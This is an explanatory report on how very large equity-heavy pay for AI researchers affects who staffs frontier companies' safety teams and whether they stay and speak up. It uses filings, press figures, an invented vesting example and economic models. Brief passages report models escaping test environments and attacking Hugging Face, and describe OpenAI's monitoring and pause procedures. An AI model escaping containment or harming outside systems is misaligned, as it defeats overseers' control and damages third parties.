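# How extreme pay competition for AI researchers affects the staffing and independence of safety teams

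## The people, the companies and how researchers are paid

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned after four months as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic because he feared that the race to build more powerful AI would end badly. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are frontier AI companies, among the few that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for a small number of researchers and offer some of them far more money than a university or a government could. They also employ many of the people who study what could go wrong with the models. The question is whether pay on this scale affects who does that work, whether they stay, and whether they object when they think their employer is about to do something dangerous.

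### What safety teams do

A safety team is the staff whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the harm an AI model could do. Some of them work on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its makers intend and to accept human oversight. Others test whether a model could, for example, break into a computer network or help somebody make a biological weapon, and write up the results. Capabilities work is mainly meant to make models more able or more useful. The two kinds of work overlap, since a researcher who gets a model to follow instructions more reliably has arguably done both, and people move between them. Coxon worked on how to train models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, so he was not a safety researcher in this sense.

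A safety finding can delay a product. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it needs safeguards during development as well. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and may recommend release, more testing or stronger protection, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

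The rules affected OpenAI's work in the summer of 2026. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its tests could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Roughly, that means finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It did so partly because of Astra and partly because OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site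 where developers share AI models. In late September, Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that the company had held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar", after its own researchers raised concerns.

All of this happened at a company competing hard for staff, so people on frontier-company pay can evidently still stop things, but outsiders cannot count the findings that led to no delay.

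Safety work also uses resources that capabilities staff want. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. This monitoring relies on access to a model's internal activity, which explains why so much safety research happens inside companies. Detectors inspect that activity at every step of the model's output and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alarm is serious and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

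Academics can do plenty of alignment research on models that anyone may download, but they cannot observe an unreleased model during training unless the company lets them. Outside organisations that test such models also need an invitation. OpenAI, for example, said it would work with government agencies and "select" safety organisations on Astra. A safety researcher who resigns therefore gives up access to the model they were studying as well as their salary, and may be able to find an equivalent model to study only at another frontier company.

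Companies also disagree with their critics about where safety staff should work within the organisation. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had given the work to senior people in existing teams. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) sets out both sides of the argument. A separate team can assess the risks as a whole, and everyone knows who made the decision. But its warnings can also be filed and not acted on, while specialists who work alongside the engineers have a better chance of changing what gets built. The choice also matters for pay incentives, because a specialist inside a product team may have a manager whose bonus or shares depend on the launch.

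### A pay package over four years

Ana is an invented researcher who joins an invented company. The numbers in this example keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of market pay.

Ana's salary is $100,000 a year. She also gets a signing bonus, a single payment for joining, of $40,000, which she must return if she leaves within a year. The rest of her pay is equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to them. She is granted 4,000 shares, worth $100 each on the day she signs, which become hers gradually over four years. This process is called vesting. Nothing vests during the first twelve months, a period known as the vesting cliff (at Anthropic it lasts six months, according to Coxon). If Ana resigns in month eleven, she keeps the salary she has earned but gets no shares and must repay the bonus. If she stays the full twelve months, 1,000 shares vest at once, and another 250 vest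 every three months after that.

In the second year the share price triples to $300. By the end of that year, 2,000 of Ana's shares have vested and 2,000 have not. The company is not listed on a stock market, so Ana cannot simply sell her shares, but the company can arrange a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) describes a real plan like this. Ana sells 500 shares in her company's offer for $150,000.

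Suppose a rival company now tries to hire Ana. If she leaves, she loses her 2,000 unvested shares, worth $600,000, so the rival offers her $600,000 of its own equity to replace them. Recruiters call this a buyout or a make-whole payment. On paper the move costs her nothing, but the new shares have their own vesting schedule and cliff, and she would be back at month zero. The offer also changes her outside option, the best job or income she could have if she left, but only for a move to that rival. A university that wanted to hire her would not have $600,000 to replace the shares.

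Ana stays, and another 1,000 shares vest in the third year. At the end of that year, the company lists on the stock market at $500 a share. She holds 2,500 vested shares worth $1.25 million but can't sell any of them because of the lock-up, a period after a listing when staff may not sell most of their shares. Most lock-ups last 180 days, according to the US regulator's guide *Initial public offerings lockup agreements*. Under Anthropic's more gradual lock-up, current and former employees could sell some shares on the first day of trading and the rest in stages over about a year, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

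In the fourth year Ana's lock-up ends, her last shares vest and the price slips to $400.

| Point in time | Share price | Vested shares she still holds | Unvested shares | Equity she loses by leaving that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | $100 | 0 | 4,000 | $400,000 |
| End of year 1 | $100 | 1,000 | 3,000 | $300,000 |
| End of year 2 | $300 | 1,500 | 2,000 | $600,000 |
| End of year 3 | $500 | 2,500 | 1,000 | $500,000 |
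| End of year 4 | $400 | 3,500 | 0 | $0 |

Over four years she has received $400,000 in salary, the $40,000 bonus and $150,000 from the tender offer, and she holds shares worth $1.4 million. The total is $1.99 million before tax, and salary is about a fifth of it. When she signed, the package was valued at $840,000.

Two things in the example matter later. The price of leaving went up in year two even though half the grant had vested by then, because the shares gained value faster than they vested. And leaving is not the only way to lose money. Suppose that at the end of year three Ana published a warning that knocked the share price from $500 to $400. She would lose $250,000 on shares she already owned, whether or not she kept her job, and the lock-up would stop her from selling first. (The zero in the last row may also never arrive. An employer who wants to keep Ana will probably give her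 a new grant before the old one runs out.)

### Independence, and three effects of pay

Independence here means the ability to reach, report and act on a finding the employer dislikes without a large personal loss. A researcher has more independence when that loss is smaller. One who speaks up despite a large loss shows courage, but she still had little independence. Besides money, she may lose access to the models, as above, and she may have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which a person promises not to criticise a company. Even Coxon's degree of independence is hard to judge, since he gave up his Anthropic shares but still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

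Pay could affect who joins a safety team, who stays and who speaks out, and arguments about money and safety tend to conflate these effects. A safety team of ten might have four members who would object in public to a reckless release. If pay triples and two years later only two members would object, the company may have hired people who care less, two of the objectors may have taken jobs elsewhere, or the same ten people may still be there but two of them now have too much to lose. The first two explanations are selection effects, which change who applies, is hired or stays rather than how the same people behave. A company could address selection through hiring and retention, but these wouldn't help with the third problem, which calls for different contracts.

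One concern about hiring is that very large offers attract people who don't share the employer's purpose, as well as motivated workers, who value both the purpose and the pay. An interviewer may struggle to tell them apart. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has expressed this concern about new recruits, according to a source in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. But many people who would be good at safety research could earn a great deal doing something else, and some have families and debts, so high pay lets a safety team hire them.

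High pay helps a safety team keep its people when the team itself offers it. Ana's unvested $600,000, for example, gives her a good reason to finish what she started. When rivals or capabilities teams offer more, safety researchers leave in the middle of projects, and Axios notes that research depends on trust and on teams that work together for a long time. Axios also found researchers moving for computing power, influence and freedom to pursue their own approach, which suggests that matching a rival's money will not always be enough to keep them.

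The two possibilities differ most in their effect on whether a researcher speaks up. Unvested or locked-up equity gives her more to lose from any objection that might get her fired or hurt the share price. Equity that she has already sold makes objecting easier, because someone with ten years of living expenses in the bank can afford to lose her job. So the same grant could make Ana more cautious in year two and bolder in year five, though how much bolder is unclear. A financial adviser told Axios that even clients in a very strong financial position often ask what would happen if their good fortune changed, so the sum that makes a person feel free may keep rising.

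### Why cause is hard to establish

It is hard to isolate the effect of pay by comparing safety teams before and after it rose sharply, because the size of the companies, the commercial pressure on them, the abilities of their models and public alarm about AI all grew over the same period. Statisticians call such factors confounders, meaning that they move together with the supposed cause and also affect the outcome. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) illustrates how closely these factors overlap. Within a few months of 2026, models at both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, the UN's human rights chief called for "cast-iron guarantees", and both companies were preparing to list on the stock market while competing hard with each other.

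Each of these could change what safety staff do even if pay did not change. A company that doubles in size will have more resignations even if no one becomes more likely to resign. Commercial pressure gives managers a reason to overrule a finding. Models that can break into networks give a safety team more to object to. Alarm gives the people who object a larger audience, and Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. These influences can have opposite effects, so we can learn little from a simple trend. If public objections rose along with pay, pay might still have silenced some people while alarm led a larger number to speak. Departures can also affect pay. A company that is losing its safety researchers may raise their pay to keep them, and high pay would then accompany departures it did not cause.

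Single events are also hard to interpret. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026, weeks after the reported break-up of the preparedness team. One could read the slowdown as proof that the team was unnecessary, or as a final result of the team's work. TNW rightly declined to infer a connection from the order of events.

A better test would compare people in the same circumstances except for the money they have at stake. Suppose Ana has a teammate who joined a year before her and whose shares have all vested, while Ana's have not. Both learn of the same alarming result on the same day. If, across many such pairs, the people with fully vested shares speak up more often, equity is a plausible reason, though an extra year of seniority is another. A researcher would need individual vesting dates and a record of objections made inside the company to make this comparison, and companies rarely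 publish either.

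## Pay figures from filings, offers and job advertisements

Companies rarely publish what individual researchers earn, so the public figures vary a lot in quality. The most reliable are those a company files with the US securities regulator, because it can be sued if they are wrong. Others come from reporters who worked from company documents. The rest is hearsay, even when it appears in respectable journalism, such as what unnamed insiders told a newspaper or what a chief executive said about a rival's offers. The filed figures mostly describe whole companies, and nearly everything known about individual offers is hearsay.

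### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta was hiring for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, after its Llama 4 model got a lukewarm reception. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had made "giant offers" to many of his staff, "like $100 million signing bonuses", and more than that in yearly pay. Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*, quoted Altman and added that other reports disputed the signing bonuses but not that the sums were very large.

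A $100 million signing bonus would soon leave a researcher free to quit or to object. If $100 million is instead the total for four years, she would get about $25 million a year and give up $75 million by resigning after the first year.

Lutz reported that top packages reached $300 million over four years, with some people earning more than $100 million in the first year and stock often vesting immediately. Those terms could explain the disagreement, because a rival chief executive who was losing staff could easily call $100 million in first-year pay a signing bonus, though strictly it is not one. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same $300 million ceiling and adds that the offers included large cash bonuses and compensation for equity that recruits left behind. So Meta probably did offer some people a lot of money up front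 as part of multi-year packages. Both the $100 million and the $300 million figures are hearsay, since neither article cites an offer letter. Fortune also drafted Lutz's article with generative AI before an editor checked it.

The figures for named people are also hearsay, though each comes from a reputable news outlet. Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models, joined Meta for a package that Lutz put at $200 million over several years. According to The Wall Street Journal, Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a Meta package with bonuses worth $1.5 billion but joined the company a few months later. *Big AI Lures Talent* does not give the terms he accepted.

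Pay on this scale was new. According to the same article, the top packages were about $500,000 in 2017 and, for senior software engineers, above $700,000 around 2023. A $300 million deal works out at $75 million a year, roughly a hundred times the 2023 figure. Most of Meta's researchers earn far less. Lutz put median pay for its research scientists at about $400,000 a year, which is still far more than public institutes and non-profits offer.

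### Stock pay and vesting at OpenAI

The Journal reported that OpenAI responded to the recruiters with more stock, faster vesting and retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. Fore (2026) reports in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* that OpenAI's stock pay in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 staff. After adjusting for inflation, that is about six times what Google's staff got before the company went public, according to the same article.

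Fore took the average from the Journal and does not name a document. But the article also puts stock pay at 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue. A reporter could hardly get a figure that exact without seeing some of the company's accounts, so the average probably counts as reported from documents. The Journal also reported that OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock pay in 2025, or $1.5 million each for 4,000 people. The two numbers probably share a source, so their agreement does little to confirm either one.

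The $1.5 million average covers everyone from researchers to sales staff. Tim Tully, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, told Fortune that research scientists at a late-stage start-up can get grants of $2 million to $4 million, but that is one investor's impression of the market. The average is also the cost for a single year. The shares an employee has built up can be worth far more if the price has risen, as it did for Ana.

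OpenAI also shortened the time new staff wait for their first shares. It cut its vesting cliff from twelve months, the industry standard, to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would remove the cliff, according to Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly made a similar change that summer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) notes that the Wall Street Journal's report on OpenAI relied on unnamed people, so the grade is hearsay. The report is fairly specific, though, and includes the reason that Fidji Simo, the head of applications, gave to staff. She wanted new employees to take risks, and OpenAI hoped they would no longer fear losing their jobs before any equity vested.

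Anthropic's six-month cliff rests on the word of Coxon, who had direct knowledge of his own contract.

Ana's grant of 4,000 shares shows how each version of the cliff affects the cost of leaving early. Suppose her shares are worth $100 each throughout the first year and, without a cliff, 250 would vest every three months.

| Ana leaves after | Keeps with a twelve-month cliff | Keeps with a six-month cliff | Keeps with no cliff |
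|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $0 | $0 | $25,000 |
| 8 months | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 11 months | $0 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| 12 months | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The cliff matters most just before it ends. Suppose that Ana finds something alarming in month eleven and expects to lose her job if she presses the point. She would gain $100,000 by keeping quiet for four more weeks under a twelve-month cliff, compared with $25,000 if there were no cliff. A six-month cliff moves the problem to month five, when she would gain $50,000 by keeping quiet for a few weeks.

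The three versions are identical after the first year, when Ana has 3,000 unvested shares and would lose them all by leaving. So OpenAI made its newest staff a little more independent but did not help anyone who had already been there a year. Competition for staff still helped people who might object in this case, even though the company's aim was to recruit. If Anthropic had had no cliff and its shares had vested monthly, Coxon would have earned about a twelfth of a four-year grant in his four months there.

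### What Anthropic's staff own

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. Its filings contain much better pay figures than anything available on Meta or OpenAI. Staff hold options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted stock units, which are promises of shares once the employee has met conditions such as working for long enough.

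Anthropic's final prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion stock units, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Multiplying the total by the listing price of $83 a share gives $232.5 billion. Dividing that by the filed headcount of about 5,300 employees on September 30 gives an average of about $43.9 million each.

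According to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026), Anthropic's seven founders are each worth about $20 billion at the same price. If the $232 billion included their combined total of roughly $140 billion, about $92 billion would remain for everybody else, an average of about $17 million per person.

The EconoTimes sum includes hardly any of the founders' wealth because it counts only options and stock units. In *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, Gerut (2026) calculates from the filing that each founder holds between 231 million and 244 million shares, of which only about 2.2 million are options they can use now and 640,000 are stock units about to vest. Nearly all the rest are shares that Anthropic issued to them long ago. The founders also received new awards in 2026. If all seven got what the filing discloses for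 Dario and Daniela Amodei, as Gerut thinks likely, the founders' part of the pool is at most about 50 million shares, worth $4 billion. That is less than 2% of the total, and without it the average for everyone else is still about $43 million.

A second calculation also shows that the $17 million figure is wrong. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.*, put the combined wealth of staff and founders at roughly $433 billion at the first-day closing price of $97.17 a share. At that price, the options and stock units are worth $272 billion and the founders' shares about $161 billion, which together match Fore's total.

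The $44 million figure also needs correcting. Staff must pay an average of $2.91 a share to exercise their options, which takes about $5 billion off the total, and they will owe tax. Former employees may hold some of the options, so dividing by current headcount may overstate what current staff own. On the other hand, the figure leaves out shares staff already own outright.

A bigger problem is that an average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds when a few people own so much. The prospectus does not show how the awards are divided among employees. Hill, a firm that invests in private companies, made estimates that the press has widely repeated. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites up to 2,800 employees with more than $10 million, and Fore gives 598 non-founders with at least $100 million. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic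 IPO Turns Over 5,000 Employees Into Millionaires* (2026) adds a reported 5,100 with more than $1 million. Subtracting these figures from one another and from the headcount gives a rough distribution.

| Value of holdings at listing | Employees (estimate) | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million or more | 600 | 11% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 2,200 | 42% |
| $1 million to $10 million | 2,300 | 43% |
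| Under $1 million | 200 | 4% |

By these estimates, the median employee has a little over $10 million, less than a quarter of the average, and the richest 600 together own at least $60 billion. The estimates come from a model and are less reliable than the filed totals. CNBC counted at least 400 people with $100 million or more, so the size of the top group is also uncertain.

Much of the spread probably comes from when people joined. A $1 million grant of stock units made when the shares were at $5 would be worth $16.6 million at $83, while a $1 million grant made just before the listing would still be worth about $1 million. The Amodeis' filed pay shows the same effect. In 2025 each took a salary of $654,167, and they received stock and options that Anthropic valued at about $13 million combined. Gerut calculates that those awards would be worth about $330 million if the company were valued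 at $2 trillion. Two people with the same job on the same safety team could therefore hold stakes that differ more than tenfold in value. This is inconvenient for managers, but it helps anyone studying the effects of pay, because they can compare people who do the same work but have different stakes.

The most relevant figure in the prospectus for independence is the 1.03 billion stock units. None had met their service condition on the day of the listing, so employees who left that day would have lost them. At $83 each, the units were worth $85 billion, or about $16 million per employee on average. Some of the options were probably unvested as well. The median loss would no doubt have been far smaller, for the same reason that the median holding is, but even a tenth of the average would have been $1.6 million.

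This money gives staff little say over the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders. Other employees also get a special class of stock that has no financial value but lets them vote on certain limited matters. A safety researcher therefore has very little power as a shareholder to stop a release they think is reckless, despite having a large stake in the share price.

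### When Anthropic's staff may sell

Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its results for 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026). The 10% limit may not apply to each person separately. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), which draws on an amended filing from November 10, describes a 10% cap on the combined locked-up holdings of directors, officers, current and former staff and consultants, excluding the founders.

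MarketWatch found in the prospectus that that cap came to about 315 million shares. If this is a tenth of the group's holdings, the group has about 3.15 billion shares and awards, worth some $261 billion at $83 each. This is further evidence that the $232 billion excludes the founders' holdings. It also suggests that directors and current and former staff hold some $30 billion in shares that the employee average leaves out.

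MarketWatch lists four more releases of 300 million to 350 million shares each, on December 15, January 5, January 19 and February 2. These seem to be mainly for other shareholders, because Fore gives the 2026 results as the next release date for staff. Another 1.7 billion shares become free to sell on the second full trading day after those results, and more follow about every two weeks after each later earnings report until the lock-up ends for everyone.

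An employee with 500,000 vested shares who sold 50,000 at the first day's closing price of $97.17 would have received about $4.9 million before tax. The next day the shares closed at $88.30, and the 450,000 that she could not sell would have lost about $4 million in value. Within two days of the listing, she would have had enough cash to live on for decades, but also millions of dollars at stake if she did anything to lower the share price. One researcher's warning would probably move the price less than an ordinary bad day does, but she could not be sure of that before publishing it.

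Someone in the middle of the range, with about $10 million, could have sold roughly $1 million on the first day if enough of it had vested. That may be enough to live on for several years without work, but perhaps not enough to buy a house in San Francisco. An employee with $1 million could have sold $100,000. The listing gave early staff much more freedom to leave than it gave recent recruits.

Anthropic also considered making rank-and-file staff sell shares through preset trading plans, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Employees on such plans fix the amounts and dates of their sales well in advance. The report does not establish that the company adopted the idea. If it did, a researcher could not decide to sell just before publishing a criticism, and would have to bear any fall in the price. The plan would also help protect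 her from accusations of trading on secret information, a real risk for anyone who knows about an alarming test result before investors do.

### Advertised pay for safety and capabilities posts

The available figures cannot show whether a company pays its safety teams less than its capabilities teams. OpenAI had more than 450 job openings in the United States in February 2026, and Fore found that salaries for many of them started above $200,000, plus equity. But that figure covers research, policy and sales jobs together. Lutz gives a range of $305,000 to $581,000 for mid-level to senior research scientists at Meta, but does not separate safety researchers from the others.

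A fair comparison of advertised salaries would match posts by company, seniority, location and date, but it would still cover only a small part of total pay. A $200,000 salary at OpenAI is about an eighth of the company's average stock award for a single year. A safety post and a capabilities post could advertise the same salary while the capabilities recruit got twice the equity. If both recruits got equal stock grants, a $30,000 difference in advertised salary could be minor relative to the stock.

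Companies also make their largest offers privately. Mark Zuckerberg drew up a list of the people he wanted and visited some of them at home. Any pay gap may well be widest among these deals, which no job page would show. Most of the recruits whom Lutz and *Big AI Lures Talent* name had built models or run companies, and none is known mainly for work on a safety team. The closest to an exception is Daniel Gross, who joined Meta after serving as chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build safe AI. However, reporters tend to write about famous names and record sums, so a safety researcher who accepted $5 million would probably not have appeared in either article.

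A safety researcher who joined Anthropic in its first years may have accumulated many times more wealth than a capabilities researcher who joined in 2026, whatever their salaries.

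## Economic theory of star pay, promotion contests and mission-driven workers

Meta's largest reported offers in 2025 were roughly a hundred times the top packages of 2023. The economist Sherwin Rosen's 1981 model of superstar pay explains how pay can rise so much more than ability. In the model, someone slightly better than the competition earns far more if several mediocre performers can't replace one excellent one, and if the excellent one can serve a much larger market with little extra effort. A singer puts the same work into a recording whether a thousand people buy it or ten million. Similarly, a researcher developing a new method for training AI models does much the same thinking whether her employer uses it in a small training run or a huge one.

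### Superstar pay and the value of safety work

Suppose one researcher can make training 1% more efficient, and the next-best candidate can manage 0.9%. At a company that spends $1 billion a year on training, the first would save $10 million a year and the second $9 million, so the company should pay up to $1 million more for the first. A company that spends $10 billion should pay up to $10 million more for the same difference in talent.

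Her actual pay depends on who else is bidding. If one company has a $10 billion budget and its closest rival has $1 billion, a little over $10 million will be enough to hire her. If two companies have $10 billion budgets, they could bid her pay up to nearly $100 million. So one rich newcomer can raise pay a great deal, even if no existing company's budget has grown.

In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) put the combined AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion in 2025, with $650 billion expected in 2026. They also cite a reported Meta offer to one researcher of $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year. If Meta accounts for a quarter of the 2026 spending, the researcher would need to make Meta's AI spending only about 0.04% more productive to justify a year's pay.

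Sanders and Schneier still think such offers are a mistake, because science is a team activity. They cite a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 in which larger collaborations had more impact, even after adjustment for self-citation. The best-known papers of the most cited scientists also tend to have many authors, and Nobel laureates publish with larger teams than they used to. The detection of gravitational waves and DeepMind's work on protein structure both came from strong institutions. They argue that a company that wants faster progress should build such an institution instead of relying on individuals.

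This evidence does little to weaken Rosen's model. Large teams may have more impact partly because promising projects attract more people and money. A large team can also make one person more valuable, since her idea improves the work of hundreds of colleagues. The stronger objection is that when hundreds of people contribute to an AI model, managers can't easily tell whose work made the difference, and they may end up paying $250 million for a reputation. Reputation does seem to matter in hiring. Sanders and Schneier cite an estimate that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. They also worry that universities are losing people who could criticise the companies from outside.

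Rosen's model implies that a profit-seeking company will undervalue safety work when other people would bear much of the damage from an accident. Suppose a safety researcher finds a way to reduce the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. Her work is worth $100 million to society, as much as the 1% saving on a $10 billion training budget. But the company would bear only $500 million of the damage, through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, so it would pay her at most $5 million for the work. Economists call the other $9.5 billion of damage an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction.

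The gap would close if courts made the company pay for all $10 billion of damage and it had the money to do so, because her work would then be worth the full $100 million to the company.

Some safety work also makes or saves money. If OpenAI's safety rules hold back a model that would earn $200 million a month, a researcher who gets adequate safeguards ready a month early could be worth close to $200 million. OpenAI's monitoring has a 20% overhead, so on an annual computing bill of $1 billion, somebody who halved that overhead would save $100 million a year. These people could earn as much as any capabilities star, for the same reason.

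A researcher whose main talent is finding reasons to delay a release is in a worse position. Her findings may save the company from a disaster, but they cost it money immediately, and most of the benefit may go to outsiders. So by Rosen's logic, the pay gap within safety teams, between people who make safety cheaper and people who find problems, may be wider than the gap between safety and capabilities staff as a whole. Comparing average pay for the two kinds of team would not reveal the gap within safety teams.

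### Promotion contests and withheld help

High pay at the top can also motivate everyone below. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, noticed that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day she becomes president, although her skills can't have tripled overnight. They explained the president's salary as a prize that makes junior people work harder for years in the hope of winning it.

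Their basic model has two equally able workers. Each worker's output is her effort, μ, plus luck. The employer can see output but can't tell how much of it came from effort. Whoever produces more gets the larger prize, W1, and the other gets W2. (In the original paper μ is a long-term investment in skill, but the reasoning is the same.) If P is a worker's chance of winning and C(μ) is what the effort costs her, she expects to end up with

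W2 + P × (W1 − W2) − C(μ).

She is sure of W2 whatever she does, so extra effort helps her only by raising P. She keeps adding effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. Since the two workers are alike, they both choose the same effort, which satisfies

C′(μ) = (W1 − W2) × g(0).

C′(μ) is the cost of one more unit of effort, and g(0) is how much that unit adds to her chance of winning when the two are level. The equation contains the gap between the prizes but not their size, which affects only whether people want to enter the contest.

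Suppose two researchers compete for a job that pays $3 million, and the loser keeps earning $1 million. If an extra hour of work a week raises the chance of promotion by one percentage point, that hour is worth 1% of the $2 million gap, or $20,000. Raising the top salary to $5 million doubles the value of the hour to $40,000. If the company instead raises both salaries by $2 million, the hour is still worth $20,000 and neither researcher works harder. In every case, each has an even chance of winning, because both make the same calculation.

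When luck matters more, g(0) is smaller because an extra hour of work does less to decide the winner, so the employer needs a larger pay gap to get the same effort. AI research involves a lot of luck, so large pay gaps could make sense even among equally talented people. In the model, competition between employers limits the gap. If a company sets it too high, its staff have to work so hard that a rival can hire them away by offering a smaller gap and less pressure.

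That limit assumes that effort is the only way to win. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, define sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's likelihood of winning, and promotion contests are one of their examples. Adding it to the model takes one step. A worker's chance of promotion depends on her lead over her rival, and she can gain a unit of lead by producing one more unit herself or by making her rival produce one less. If the cost of doing s units of damage is D(s), she will do damage until

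D′(s) = (W1 − W2) × g(0).

The right-hand side is the same as before, so the pay gap that makes people work harder also makes them undermine each other. Because both contestants do this, neither gains an advantage, and the employer loses output from both.

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, concluded that some pay compression is efficient among people whose rewards depend on how they compare with one another. But the best workers may resent the compression, and in the AI market they can leave.

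Sabotage is probably rare in a research laboratory. Refusing to help is easier, and nobody can prove it. If spending an afternoon fixing a colleague's code lowers a researcher's chance of promotion by one percentage point, it costs her $20,000 in expected pay when the pay gap is $2 million and $200,000 when the gap is $20 million. Under equal pay, helping would still take her afternoon but would not lower her expected pay.

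Safety staff need a lot of this help because they rely on other researchers for early versions of a model, computing time and honest accounts of what went wrong in training. They also slow those researchers down. A three-month delay that reduces a team leader's chance of promotion by ten percentage points costs that leader an expected $200,000 if promotion comes with a pay gap of $2 million, and $2 million if the gap is $20 million. The economic model therefore predicts that as prizes grow, capabilities staff will be less willing to give safety reviewers an early look at their work and more inclined to contest a bad finding.

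If the reviewer competes with the team leader for the same promotion, blocking the launch improves her chances. Colleagues will find it hard to tell a sincere warning from an attack on a rival, and can dismiss it as office politics. A company could avoid this by ranking safety staff only against each other, which is easier when they form a separate team. This counts against moving them into product teams, as OpenAI reportedly did with its preparedness specialists in 2026.

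Shares give employees a reason to cooperate, since they lose money when the company does badly, but that reason is weak in a very large company. At a company worth $1 trillion, an employee with $10 million in shares bears one hundred-thousandth of any loss. If her refusal to help costs the company $1 billion, her shares lose $10,000 in value. A promotion worth several million dollars would easily outweigh that.

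### Work that is hard to measure

Finding an unexpected danger in a model may take months, and a researcher who finds nothing may have been lazy or unlucky, or the model may be safe. Her manager can count the tests she completed much more easily than judge how hard she looked. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs that combine easily measured tasks with tasks that are hard to measure.

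Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 paper "Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" discusses paying teachers according to their students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, which teachers can also encourage. A bonus for test scores leads teachers to put more effort into basic skills, partly by putting less into everything else.

The formal argument assumes that people do some work without a bonus because they enjoy it up to a point. Suppose a safety researcher is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. Her manager can ask for 20 hours of standard tests and 20 hours of looking for new dangers. If the manager then pays an extra $100 for each hour of standard tests and nothing extra for looking for new dangers, a researcher who cares only about money and total hours moves all 40 hours to the tests, and may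 work a few more. If nobody looks for new dangers, the safety programme could be close to worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when the unmeasured task is essential, as in this example, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

The employer can also reorganise the jobs. In their model, it is better to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else, then pay the first a strong bonus and the second a weaker one or none. At a frontier company, this could mean bonuses for engineers who speed up training and a flat salary for the team that looks for dangers. Putting a safety specialist in a product team with a launch bonus would be about the worst arrangement.

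However, their analysis also contains an argument for paying safety staff in shares. They compare employees, who use assets that belong to somebody else, with contractors, who own their assets and so look after them. An employee on commission may run down the company's reputation or equipment to increase this month's output, whereas a part-owner has a reason to protect them. If a hidden danger would eventually cause an accident and lower the share price, a researcher with shares has a financial reason to look for it even though her manager can't measure the search. The incentive is weak for one employee among thousands, and it covers only harm that lowers the share price.

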